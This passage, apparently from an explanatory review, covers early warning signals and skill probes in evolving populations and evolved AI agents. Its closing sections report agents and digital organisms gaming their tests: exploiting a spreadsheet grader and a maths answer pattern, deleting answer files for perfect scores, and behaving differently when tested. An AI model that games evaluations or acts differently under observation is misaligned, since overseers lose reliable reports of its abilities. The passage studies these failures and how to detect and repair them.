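*Migration feedback induces emergent ecotypes and abrupt transitions in evolving populations* (2023) found a similar signal in a model of two connected habitats. As migration between them changed, different types of organism became able to coexist, and recovery was slowest at these transitions. But the signal worked only if the genotypes of the emerging type were already present in small numbers.

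The chance discovery of a portal doesn't meet this condition, because until the discovery the old population remains stable and the new genotype doesn't exist. In the 30-bit example, a string with two finished blocks has the same fitness whether the third block needs one more correct bit or seven. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the average fitness or its fluctuations how close the population is to completing the block. The lack of a warning signal is no reason to conclude that a jump is unlikely.

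Early warning signals are unreliable even outside evolution. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, conclude that abrupt change and slowing down can each occur without the other. Titus, Gelbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe systems in which variance falls before a change, because the range of stable states narrows and the pull back toward them gets stronger. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for honey bee colony collapse.

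Experimenters can often detect a takeover early. A variant that is 10% fitter than the rest raises average fitness by only 1% when it makes up a tenth of the population, so lineage records could show its steady growth well before the average changed noticeably. This gives some warning that an ability will spread, but only after the ability has arisen.

### Do probes of partial skills work better?

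A probe tests the current agents for something that might lead to the ability. The most direct kind examines what their offspring could do. *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* measured the fitness of every program one mutation away from the most common program in an Avida population. A program of 50 instructions, with 25 alternatives at each site, has 1,250 such mutants.

Such a scan can detect a portal that fluctuations in fitness don't reveal, but it may not give much warning. At the mutation rate in Lenski and colleagues' experiment, each copy of the program has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a particular mutation, so a population that makes 1,000 copies per generation will probably find the portal within a few dozen generations. Looking two mutations ahead would give more warning, but would require about 766,000 tests.

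The scan can also miss a portal next to a rare program. In Lenski and colleagues' lineage, the genotype immediately before EQU was so rare that a scan of the most common program would probably have missed it.

An experimenter can't list every edit a language model might propose, and can only sample them. If none of 300 proposed edits to a saved agent produces the ability, the chance that a given edit would produce it could still be as high as 1%.

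Another approach is to measure behaviours that the final ability seems to require. Zeng and colleagues measured how often coding agents ran a test or other check immediately after changing a file. One method raised this rate by 8.7 points and another lowered it by 18 points, but neither change was visible in the share of tasks solved. They also measured the share of checks whose output would reveal a failure, which had 13 to 57 times less noise variance than passes and failures. The researchers caution that passing more of these intermediate checks doesn't necessarily mean solving more tasks.

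Probes are therefore more promising than general warning signals when the experimenter knows which partial skills matter. The experimenter can test a probe by recording it in many runs and checking whether the ability follows high readings more often than low ones. Replays can also test a probe, since a useful probe should rise when the chance of success does. But replays can't guide the original run because, as Ferguson and Lalejini point out, they take longer than letting the run finish.

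### Agents that exploit the test

An agent can also get a much better score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Zeng and colleagues examined large gains on 12 benchmarks and found that many came from such flaws. One spreadsheet test read formulas without calculating them, so every formula counted as an empty cell. Agents gained about 30 points, largely by writing plain numbers instead of formulas. On a mathematics test, 85 questions included the option that a stronger result than the other correct answer could be proved, and this option was right every time.

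The researchers added a single sentence to the original agent's instructions, such as one telling it to write numbers instead of formulas. This reproduced a median of 90% of the evolved agents' gain across the cases they tested. When they repaired the flawed tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

Noisy selection makes this problem worse, because a shortcut worth 30 points stands out from noise that easily hides a real improvement of one or two points. Held-out tasks don't help if the same faulty program grades them, so the experimenter also needs a second way of grading, such as a different program or a person who reads a sample of answers.

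*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects earlier cases from researchers. In one experiment, a test scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the answer files, and the test gave full marks to every program when the files were missing. The researchers discovered this when they inspected the programs, which were still clearly broken. Lineage records could also have raised suspicion, because a takeover spreads from parent to offspring and can't give unrelated programs perfect scores at the same moment. Restoring the files before each test would have exposed the problem immediately.

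Charles Ofria encountered a subtler case in Avida. To keep programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

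Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment, but some programs began performing the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors. An experimenter who suspects something similar can compare how agents behave during the test and during the rest of the run.

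A suspicious result can still be genuine. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than its developers thought possible. The developers expected to find a scoring error, but they tested the program on every possible input and it was always right. It needed fewer rules because it made use of the order in which the system applied them. In Zeng and colleagues' study, two methods improved agents by 16 to 32 points on simulated household tasks, with no known flaw in the test. The original agent could remember only its last two steps, and one run gained 29 points by changing only this setting.
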